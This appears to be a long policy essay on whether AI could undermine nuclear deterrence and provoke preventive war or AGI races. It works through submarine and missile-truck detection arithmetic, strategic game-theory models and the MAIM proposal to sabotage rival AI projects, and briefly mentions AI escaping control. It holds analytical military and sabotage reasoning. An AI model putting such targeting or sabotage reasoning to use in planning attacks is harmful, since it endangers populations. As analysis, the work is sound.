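AI could help find submarines by combining clues too weak to use separately. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described a system that would merge data from sonar, magnetic detectors, intercepted signals and satellite radar. The radar might pick up the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could cover areas the other sensors miss.

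The main difficulty in finding submarines is false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in ten million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 100,000 squares. If its software mistakes noise for a submarine in one of every thousand squares it searches, each sweep produces about 100 false contacts and at most ten real ones. AI that made a tenth as many of these mistakes would cut the false contacts to about ten, but the defender could bring the number back to about 100 with 90 convincing decoys. A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

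Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a program tracking a submarine loses it once false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the sensors, the water and how the submarine moves, none of which the program controls.

Finding a submarine also depends on chance. A perfect sensor that sweeps the whole search area in time *T* would be sure to find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may slip into water that has already been searched. In the simplest model, the probability of having found it after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), which is 63 percent after one full sweep's worth of searching, 95 percent after three, and 99 percent after about 4.6, but never 100 percent. More sensors make *T* shorter, but the attacker has to find every submarine and then track each one until the attack.

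Trailing a submarine has become harder too. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the hunter must manoeuvre to locate its target. The hunter must also be faster than the submarine while staying just as quiet. Stefanick doubts that drones will manage this in the next decade or two, because they lack endurance and can be detected when they communicate.

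Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions. According to Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute, both countries have filled these waters with fixed and mobile sensors, backed by aircraft, ships and mines. An intruding submarine therefore risks discovery for as long as it searches. If the defender's detection rate is three times the intruder's, the defender will find the intruder before the intruder finds its target three times out of four. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer over known sensors.

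These advantages lead Stefanick to expect missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez agrees in the most recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). He looked at quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to the submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans* (2020) was more pessimistic, stating in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "May Be Insuperable". Sanchez's conclusion is strong evidence about the technologies he examined and weaker evidence about sensors that a superintelligent system might design, though nobody has described such a sensor.

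### What it takes to sink a whole fleet

Even an attacker that is very good at hunting submarines will miss some. Suppose it has the same chance of finding and destroying each submarine, and that success against one does not change its chances against the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Average survivors out of 10 | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 20 in a larger fleet |
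|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

An attacker that is 90 percent sure of sinking each of ten submarines will fail to sink them all about two times in three. To be 99 percent sure of sinking all ten, it needs to be 99.9 percent sure of sinking each one. Even one survivor matters, because a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. The United States has fourteen missile submarines, according to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*. Any in port during an attack would be easy targets.

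The table understates the risk of losing the whole fleet if the submarines share a weakness. Boats of the same class have similar hulls and machinery, and their crews follow similar procedures. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 percent chance of exposing the entire fleet and a 10 percent chance of exposing none of it. Each submarine still has a 90 percent chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all ten rises from 35 percent to 90 percent. If the sensor is equally likely to work or fail, the chance of losing all ten is one in two, compared with one in a thousand in the table. Putting some warheads on trucks or aircraft would reduce this risk, but building ten more submarines of the same kind would not.

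Something like this happened to the Soviet Union. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their voyages, according to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End*. The Soviet boats were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who once commanded the US Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Soviet leaders learned how exposed their submarines were from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, and then made the boats quieter. American submarines had no such problem in the same years, which supports Cote's (2019) view that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

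Relying on a shared weakness is also a gamble for the attacker. In the new sensor example, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing the whole fleet instead of a single stray boat.

The attacker would have to judge that risk without a full test. It could check a tracking system in peacetime by predicting where a submarine was and waiting for it to surface or return to port. But it couldn't rehearse sinking every submarine at once, and the defender might keep its best decoys and jammers for wartime. Suppose the system has an estimated 99 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, independently of the others, which gives about a 90 percent chance of sinking them all. If the attacker's leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the system has a flaw that would let at least one escape, the chance falls to about 72 percent. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe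 an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon is, and believe it enough to attack.

### Tracking missile trucks

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and often move at night or under cloud. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because much of the data already exists. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so plenty of photographs exist for training software to recognise them.

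An attacker doesn't need an exact position if it can bombard the whole area where a truck might be. Suppose a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres. Half an hour after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, which would take about 100 warheads to cover. Five minutes after the sighting, the circle is 79 square kilometres, and three warheads might be enough. AI that shortens the time between a sighting and an attack could therefore make an impossible attack affordable. (Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the real areas would be smaller.)

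A warhead fired from another continent takes up to half an hour to arrive, and a truck carrying missiles can keep moving in the meantime. To hit the truck after spotting it, the attacker would have to fire from much closer or correct the warhead's aim in flight.

Defenders can cheaply make the search harder by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and using their radios less. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached. In a crisis, defenders could also jam or destroy satellites, though that might look like the start of a war. The cheaper measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

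AI may also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may be most useful for deception and could act as a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues list the same device as a threat to mutually assured destruction. The disagreement is partly about who would use it. A defender that makes false trucks appear on the enemy's sensors protects its ability to retaliate, while an attacker that conceals its preparations makes a surprise attack easier.

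### Stopping a weakened reply

Missile defence is easier after a largely successful first strike. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 200 warheads. A defence that stops 95 percent of them lets ten through. To have a fifty-fifty chance of stopping all 200, it would need about a 99.7 percent chance of stopping each one. If only ten warheads survive the first strike, the same 95 percent defence has a 60 percent chance of stopping every one.

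The defender has less than 30 minutes to do this against intercontinental missiles, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict their paths faster and might be better at telling warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors. But the software would need reliable data about enemy decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also stage misleading missile tests. A decoy that fools one interceptor may also fool the rest, so the errors would not be independent here either.

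A country must then build the interceptors. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thought it might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one. Building on that scale would give rivals years to add warheads and decoys, which are often cheaper than interceptors. Rivals could also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate state might smuggle bombs into enemy territory before a war.

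### Cutting the line of command

The order to retaliate must also get through, which was one of the hurdles Wohlstetter identified. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Attackers could already destroy many of the fixed ones. AI might help them track command aircraft and mobile command posts on land, or aim weapons at warning satellites.

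Other parts would be much harder to disable. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing where they are does not help an attacker much. The major powers also have hundreds or thousands of satellites, and they send orders over several networks that use different frequencies and software. This variety makes it less likely that one flaw would disable everything.

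Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the rival's networks for a long time, and if the intrusion were discovered, it could look like the start of a nuclear war. The attacker could not test its methods on the real system, and a copy would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world. The defender would also be using AI to find and repair weaknesses. The two experts gave this interview in late 2025, and the part of their case about cyberattack is the most likely to become outdated.

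Even a temporary failure might give an attacker a few hours of confusion in which to find more trucks and submarines. States have therefore arranged for retaliation to go ahead without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leadership was destroyed. An attacker would have to defeat these arrangements as well, without knowing exactly what they were.

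### How much success would be enough?

The two camps disagree partly about what counts as success. Winter-Levy describes two views among nuclear specialists. Most academics think the number of surviving weapons hardly matters unless an attacker can destroy virtually all of them. If a rival has 300 weapons and an attack destroys 90 percent, the remaining 30 could still devastate the attacker. The other view, which has long shaped American policy, is that governments should try to limit the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took the second view might find a 95 percent effective attack tempting if it already thought war was unavoidable.

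This argument predates current AI systems. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, as American weapons became better at destroying Russian and Chinese ones. Their case required only steady gains in accuracy and surveillance, not superintelligence. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes a renewed warning in 2023, which stressed that conventional wars were increasing the danger of nuclear escalation.

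The second disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to adapt in time, as they have since the 1950s, but accept that defenders may fail to do so if AI improves faster than states can change their forces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could put deterrence at risk, and notes that a successful disarming strike could start and end a war within hours.

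How much warning a defender gets would depend on how its forces were threatened. Filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors takes years, and rivals would see it happening. Better software for analysing satellite pictures could be ready much sooner, and rivals might not notice. Mobile launchers and command networks are therefore more likely to become vulnerable suddenly, which would hurt China and Russia more than the United States, which has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles. Countries would have more time to respond to threats to their submarines or to new missile defences, unless AI also made it possible to build the hardware very quickly.

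A country would not immediately turn a technical lead into a war plan. Armed forces take a long time to test new systems and retrain people, and leaders may refuse to use an advantage they have. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. That example offers limited reassurance, because the early arsenal was small and American leaders did not expect to lose their advantage to a superintelligent rival.

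In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, whether or not it would undermine nuclear deterrence. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, every country, including the winner, will be in greater danger because rivals will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate. The second point is weaker if the leader can disarm its rivals before they react, but the leader would have to be very sure it could.

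### When a government merely fears it could be disarmed

A government may take these risks even if its weapons are safe, because it cannot see how well a rival's software works and the rival cannot easily prove that the software is ineffective. In 2018, RAND reported "significant potential" for AI to undermine nuclear security, according to the Genetic Literacy Project.

The obvious response is to build more warheads and spread them over more launchers. That makes a disarming attack harder, but rivals may see the larger arsenal as preparation for a first strike. AI is arriving when such a build-up is already under way. Daryl Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

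A frightened government might also give local commanders the authority to fire, so that an attack on the capital could not prevent retaliation. That would also make an unauthorised launch more likely. Faster trucks have more accidents, and crews that keep radio silence are harder to call back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

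Launch on warning, or firing before the enemy's missiles land, would leave the least time to correct a mistake. If a country had one serious false alarm a year and a real attack came once a century, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. A government that expects to lose all its weapons would have only minutes to decide, with little chance for someone like Stanislav Petrov to doubt the computer.

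The same fear could lead governments to hand more of the decision to machines. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines automated retaliation both as protection against a disarming attack and as a way to make nuclear threats more effective. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that awareness of the dangers could also make governments more careful about where they use AI.

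Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments search their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and keep lines of communication with rivals open for use in a crisis. They also want officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a decisive weapon. A rival that believes such talk may put its missiles on higher alert long before the weapon exists.

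## When does a rival's coming advantage make it rational to attack early?

A government that expects a rival to overtake it can trust the rival's promises of good behaviour, or it can attack while it still has a chance of winning. If nobody can enforce those promises, the rival will be free to break them once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a preventive war between two governments that would both have preferred a deal.

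### Why both sides may reject a deal

War is destructive, so two states about to fight could in principle do better by dividing what they dispute according to their chances of winning. Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states that understand this still fight.

Secrecy is one reason to attack early. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were so sure of their strength that they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win.

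Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

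A rising state has a similar difficulty. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a state that is weak now and may have to promise a stronger rival concessions over many years to avoid a war. Once the state is strong enough to stop making concessions, it will want to stop, and the rival knows this from the start. If the concessions the rival can count on are worth less to it than a war now, it attacks.

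### How large a shift justifies an attack?

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with the lower probability *q*. It would suffer losses of *c* in a war now, and the rising state would suffer losses of *k* in a later war, both measured as shares of what is at stake.

Attacking now is worth *p* − *c* to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will later accept no less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − *q* − *k*. The most the declining state can keep is therefore *q* + *k*. It does better by attacking if *p* − *c* is greater than *q* + *k*, or:

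*p* − *q* > *c* + *k*

An early attack is rational when the declining state's chance of winning would fall by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the table, that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the two sides share the costs equally.

| Kind of attack | Combined costs | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Attack |
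| War with nuclear retaliation | 2 | −0.50 | 1.00 | Wait |
| Sabotage | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.06 | Attack |

The fall of 0.45 justifies a conventional war but not a nuclear one. With nuclear retaliation, the rising state would lose more by fighting later than it could gain, so it cannot use the threat of war to take anything. Sabotage causes losses of only 0.02, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.47 would justify it, provided it works and does not lead to anything worse. If it had a 5 percent chance of starting a war with combined losses of 2, the expected losses would rise to 0.12, and a small shift would no longer justify it.

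The two costs in the condition apply at different times, which matters if advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. A rising state that could destroy its rival's missiles before launch would have little to fear from a later war. Its cost *k* would fall almost to zero, and waiting would be worth only 0.05 to the declining state instead of 1. Attacking now is worth −0.5 because the rising state can still retaliate, so a nuclear attack remains worse than waiting. But the declining state has a much stronger reason to look for a less damaging alternative.

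In Powell's version of the condition, the harm from war is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. With a fall of 0.45, war is rational if it would destroy less than about 31 percent of the prize. This version suits wars over territory, but a nuclear war can do more harm than the whole prize is worth.

The speed of the shift also matters, because a rising state can make concessions before the balance changes. In the conventional case, it could let its rival have everything in dispute until then. This would prevent the war if the years before the shift made up more than about 29 percent of the value of the whole future. A rise that takes decades may allow such a deal, but if the shift is only months away, the rising state has very little to offer.

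Powell shows that the same mechanism produces pre-emptive attacks. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power toward the rival. Suppose each side would win 60 percent of the time if it attacked first and 40 percent if it was attacked. If the combined costs of war are less than 20 percent of the value of what is in dispute, no agreement can hold, because at least one side would gain by attacking. Crisis stability and arms-race stability can therefore fail for the same reason.

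The theory does not explain every such war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state should avoid war and let its power grow. Yet the paper counts Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that chose to fight. The leader in an AI race might also attack, perhaps because it expects its rivals to interfere before it finishes.

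### When losing is permanent

The model measures the cost of war as a share of what is at stake, so the same war has a lower cost when the stakes are higher. Suppose a nuclear war would cost twice as much as a disputed province is worth. If the loser would instead fall under permanent foreign rule, and both governments consider that ten times as important as the province, the same war costs only 0.2 of what is at stake, which moves the case from the second row of the table to the first.

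That result assumes that the harm from war stays fixed while the stakes grow. A nuclear war that killed most of the population would be about as bad as anything it was meant to prevent, so most governments would still have reason to avoid one. The exceptions would be leaders who thought subjection worse than destruction, and leaders who believed they could fight a limited war. The hope of recovering later has made past defeats easier to accept, and a permanent defeat would remove it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to advanced AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

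Extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is different, because the rising state would die as well. If both governments agreed that the risk was high, neither would want to build the system and they would have nothing to fight over. The danger of conflict comes from disagreement about the risk. A leading state that sees a 1 percent chance of extinction may continue, while a rival that sees a 20 percent chance may think almost any sabotage is justified. The leading state could not buy off the rival with a share of the profits, because the rival would not survive to receive it if the AI caused extinction.

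### What preventive attacks have achieved

Some American officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953, so the government believed it had more time than it did. NSC-68, a government policy paper from 1950, rejected preventive war, partly because an attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender.

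American officials looked more closely at attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They considered air strikes, sabotage and landing commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials who studied the question in 1964 thought that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance very little and that bombing would delay the programme by a few years at best. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested a bomb on 16 October. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so a raid on its plutonium plants might have achieved nothing.

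On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the raid closed one route to a bomb. Saddam Hussein instead put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and Iraq may have been within a few years of a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. How much time the raid gained overall is disputed, and it may even have made Iraq try harder.

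Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran did not respond with military force.

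In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States then struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks delayed the program but left other governments knowing less about what remained of it.

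These cases fit the theory's emphasis on how much a war would hurt the attacker. The United States chose not to attack one country with a huge army and another that its officials did not expect to shift the balance of power much. Israel attacked Iraq while Iraq was already at war with Iran, and attacked Iran in 2025 after weakening Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of expected harm from differences between leaders, and historians can usually find an expected harm or a shift in power that fits what a government did.

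The cases also show a weakness in the simple condition, which assumes that an attack stops the shift for good. Suppose the attack only postpones the shift, and the time gained accounts for a tenth of the value of the future. Avoiding a fall of 0.45 for that time is then worth only 0.045. That is less than the 0.2 the attacker would lose in a conventional war, but more than twice what it would lose through the sabotage in the table. Governments may therefore prefer sabotage even when it does little lasting damage, though they may have to keep repeating it.

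### Can rivals hold back from a race?

A government that fears its rival's AI can also try to build the same technology first. Rivals can avoid a race in some models of this choice but not in others.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest. It starts with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept, then changes them one at a time. Each number is the payoff to one state, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

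| Reason for the change | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The starting point is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

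Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because racing increases several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it.

Racing alone is less valuable because a lead may not bring dominance. A state might need to be far ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might create a large enough lead. But it would also make the state more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it would not dominate its rivals.

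At this stage, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Much therefore depends on the last change, which makes mutual restraint the best outcome. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. Different payoffs ranked in the same order would move that threshold, possibly to a very low level.

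The last change is also the easiest to question, because it assumes that states can find ways to cooperate and to check that others are keeping their word, which many supporters of racing doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state's behaviour affects its rival's, so a government that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one. They did not think the United States and China were in a full race in 2025, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

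### The suicide region

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with that last possibility. It models two states that can each deploy AGI before they know it is safe. The first to deploy wins everything if the system works, and both suffer equally if it causes a catastrophe.

Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI to the winner, *s* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are:

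- Deploying first: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *s*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *sV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AGI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and each side loses 10 in a catastrophe. A state that ignored its rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 12. A state that expected its rival to deploy would deploy for any prize worth more than 2. If the prize is worth 6, the expected value is −3 for deploying first and −5 for letting the rival go first. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If each side lost 100 in a catastrophe, the region would stretch from 2 to 102.

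Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. Waiting then has a payoff of 0 instead of −5, so the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the destruction it would bring. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for policymakers, which concludes that mutual destruction no longer deters anyone in an AGI race because both sides face that risk whether or not they join.

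The danger grows if each side thinks its own system is safer. In the example, suppose a government gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the government would want to go first for any prize, however small. Both governments could reason this way, and the more they feared a catastrophe, the stronger their reason to go first would seem. This may be the most realistic part of the model, since Tan quotes the heads of several AI companies giving similar reasons for competing.

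*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a related result for companies. Above a certain market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

### Why the models disagree

The catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison because he assumes that the rival will deploy if a state waits. Suppose instead that it will do so with probability *r*, and that otherwise nothing happens. A state should then deploy first only if the prize is worth more than:

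(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*

The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold only if there is some chance that the rival will also wait. With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 3 if the chance of that is 90 percent, and 7 if it is 50 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead, a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait raises the threshold from 2 to 12.

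Tan defends his assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That is reasonable for the last weeks before deployment, when a government may have no time to negotiate or find out what its rival is doing, but less convincing for earlier years, when governments can still influence each other's plans.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Dung co-wrote, models the danger as depending on the choices of two states. Each can race or pause, where pausing means slower, safe development, so a state that pauses can still win. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state builds superintelligence first, and none if a pausing state does. Between equally capable states, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to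 about 82 percent when the technology is fairly predictable.

A state that pauses alone therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12 percent. If both pause, the risk disappears. When the winner takes everything, the formulas give three ranges for equal rivals:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
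| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause |

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the rivals are unequal in strength, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers, whose forecasts are very uncertain, so the exact boundaries deserve little weight. The contrast with Tan's model is more informative. A larger catastrophe encourages restraint in only one of the two models, because only in that model can a state reduce the danger by holding back.

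The loser's share also matters in all three models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate, while Tan assumes in his main case that the loser gets nothing. He shows that sharing the prize could eliminate the suicide region. In the example, the loser would need about 45 percent of the prize. But a completely dominant winner could break its promise to share, which is the same commitment problem. Tan also proposes making states deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could pay that much when the catastrophe is global ruin, though smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

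The games in Tan and in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't give players the option of attacking a rival, but RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* does consider attacks. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable.

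Inside the suicide region, sabotage could also look better than racing. In the earlier example with a prize worth 6, a state's expected value is −3 if it deploys first and −5 if it lets its rival deploy. Suppose sabotage lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of stopping the rival. If success leaves both sides where they were, sabotage has an expected value of −2.7, slightly better than racing. A 10 percent chance of starting a war that lowers the saboteur's payoff by 20 would reduce that to −4.7, worse than racing. The choice then depends on whether the rival would treat the sabotage as an act of war.

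## Can threats of sabotage stop states from building superintelligence?

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without great expense or loss, provided the rival does not respond with war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that relies on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments expecting sabotage will not start projects likely to produce superintelligence.

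### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival because the rival might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the proposal's critics, points out that the risk of losing control gives even allies a reason to object.

Threats of sabotage are meant mainly to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about fitting a decade of research into a year. At that speed, a country that began six months ahead would be 15 months ahead after one month and five years ahead after six months, if its rival continued at the old pace.

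Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state would start low and climb only if its rival's project continued, so the rival would have several chances to back down. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose ways to keep the escalation ladder from leading to war. Governments would explain the rungs to one another in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Eventually they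 would allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance or escape control |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
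| What it threatens to destroy | The attacker's society | The project, and more if that fails |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| What happens if nobody acts | Peace continues | The leading project may succeed |

The last row is the most important difference. Nuclear rivals can keep the peace by doing nothing, but under MAIM a state that does nothing may lose everything. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that this turns the logic of the Cold War upside down. As Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes it, peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one. (Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack pre-emptive, although by the usual definition it is preventive.)

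*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that make MAD effective. These include the ability to identify an attacker, retaliation that survives a first strike and reaches its target, a clear and visible trigger, weapons that do not launch themselves, and a shared understanding of the danger. They think AI development lacks most of these features and that the rest are doubtful.

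Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They are right about the survival of retaliatory forces, since a state that attacks a project before the project can harm it still has all its forces. They also set a lower standard for success. MAIM has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify, whereas MAD has had to hold for decades.

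Their reply about attribution is weaker. They say that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can tell who did it. That is true if the only aim is to make the project fail. But they also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, its developers may blame a software fault or the wrong country. To send that warning, the saboteur has to reveal itself, and then the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

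### Would the threat make a state stop?

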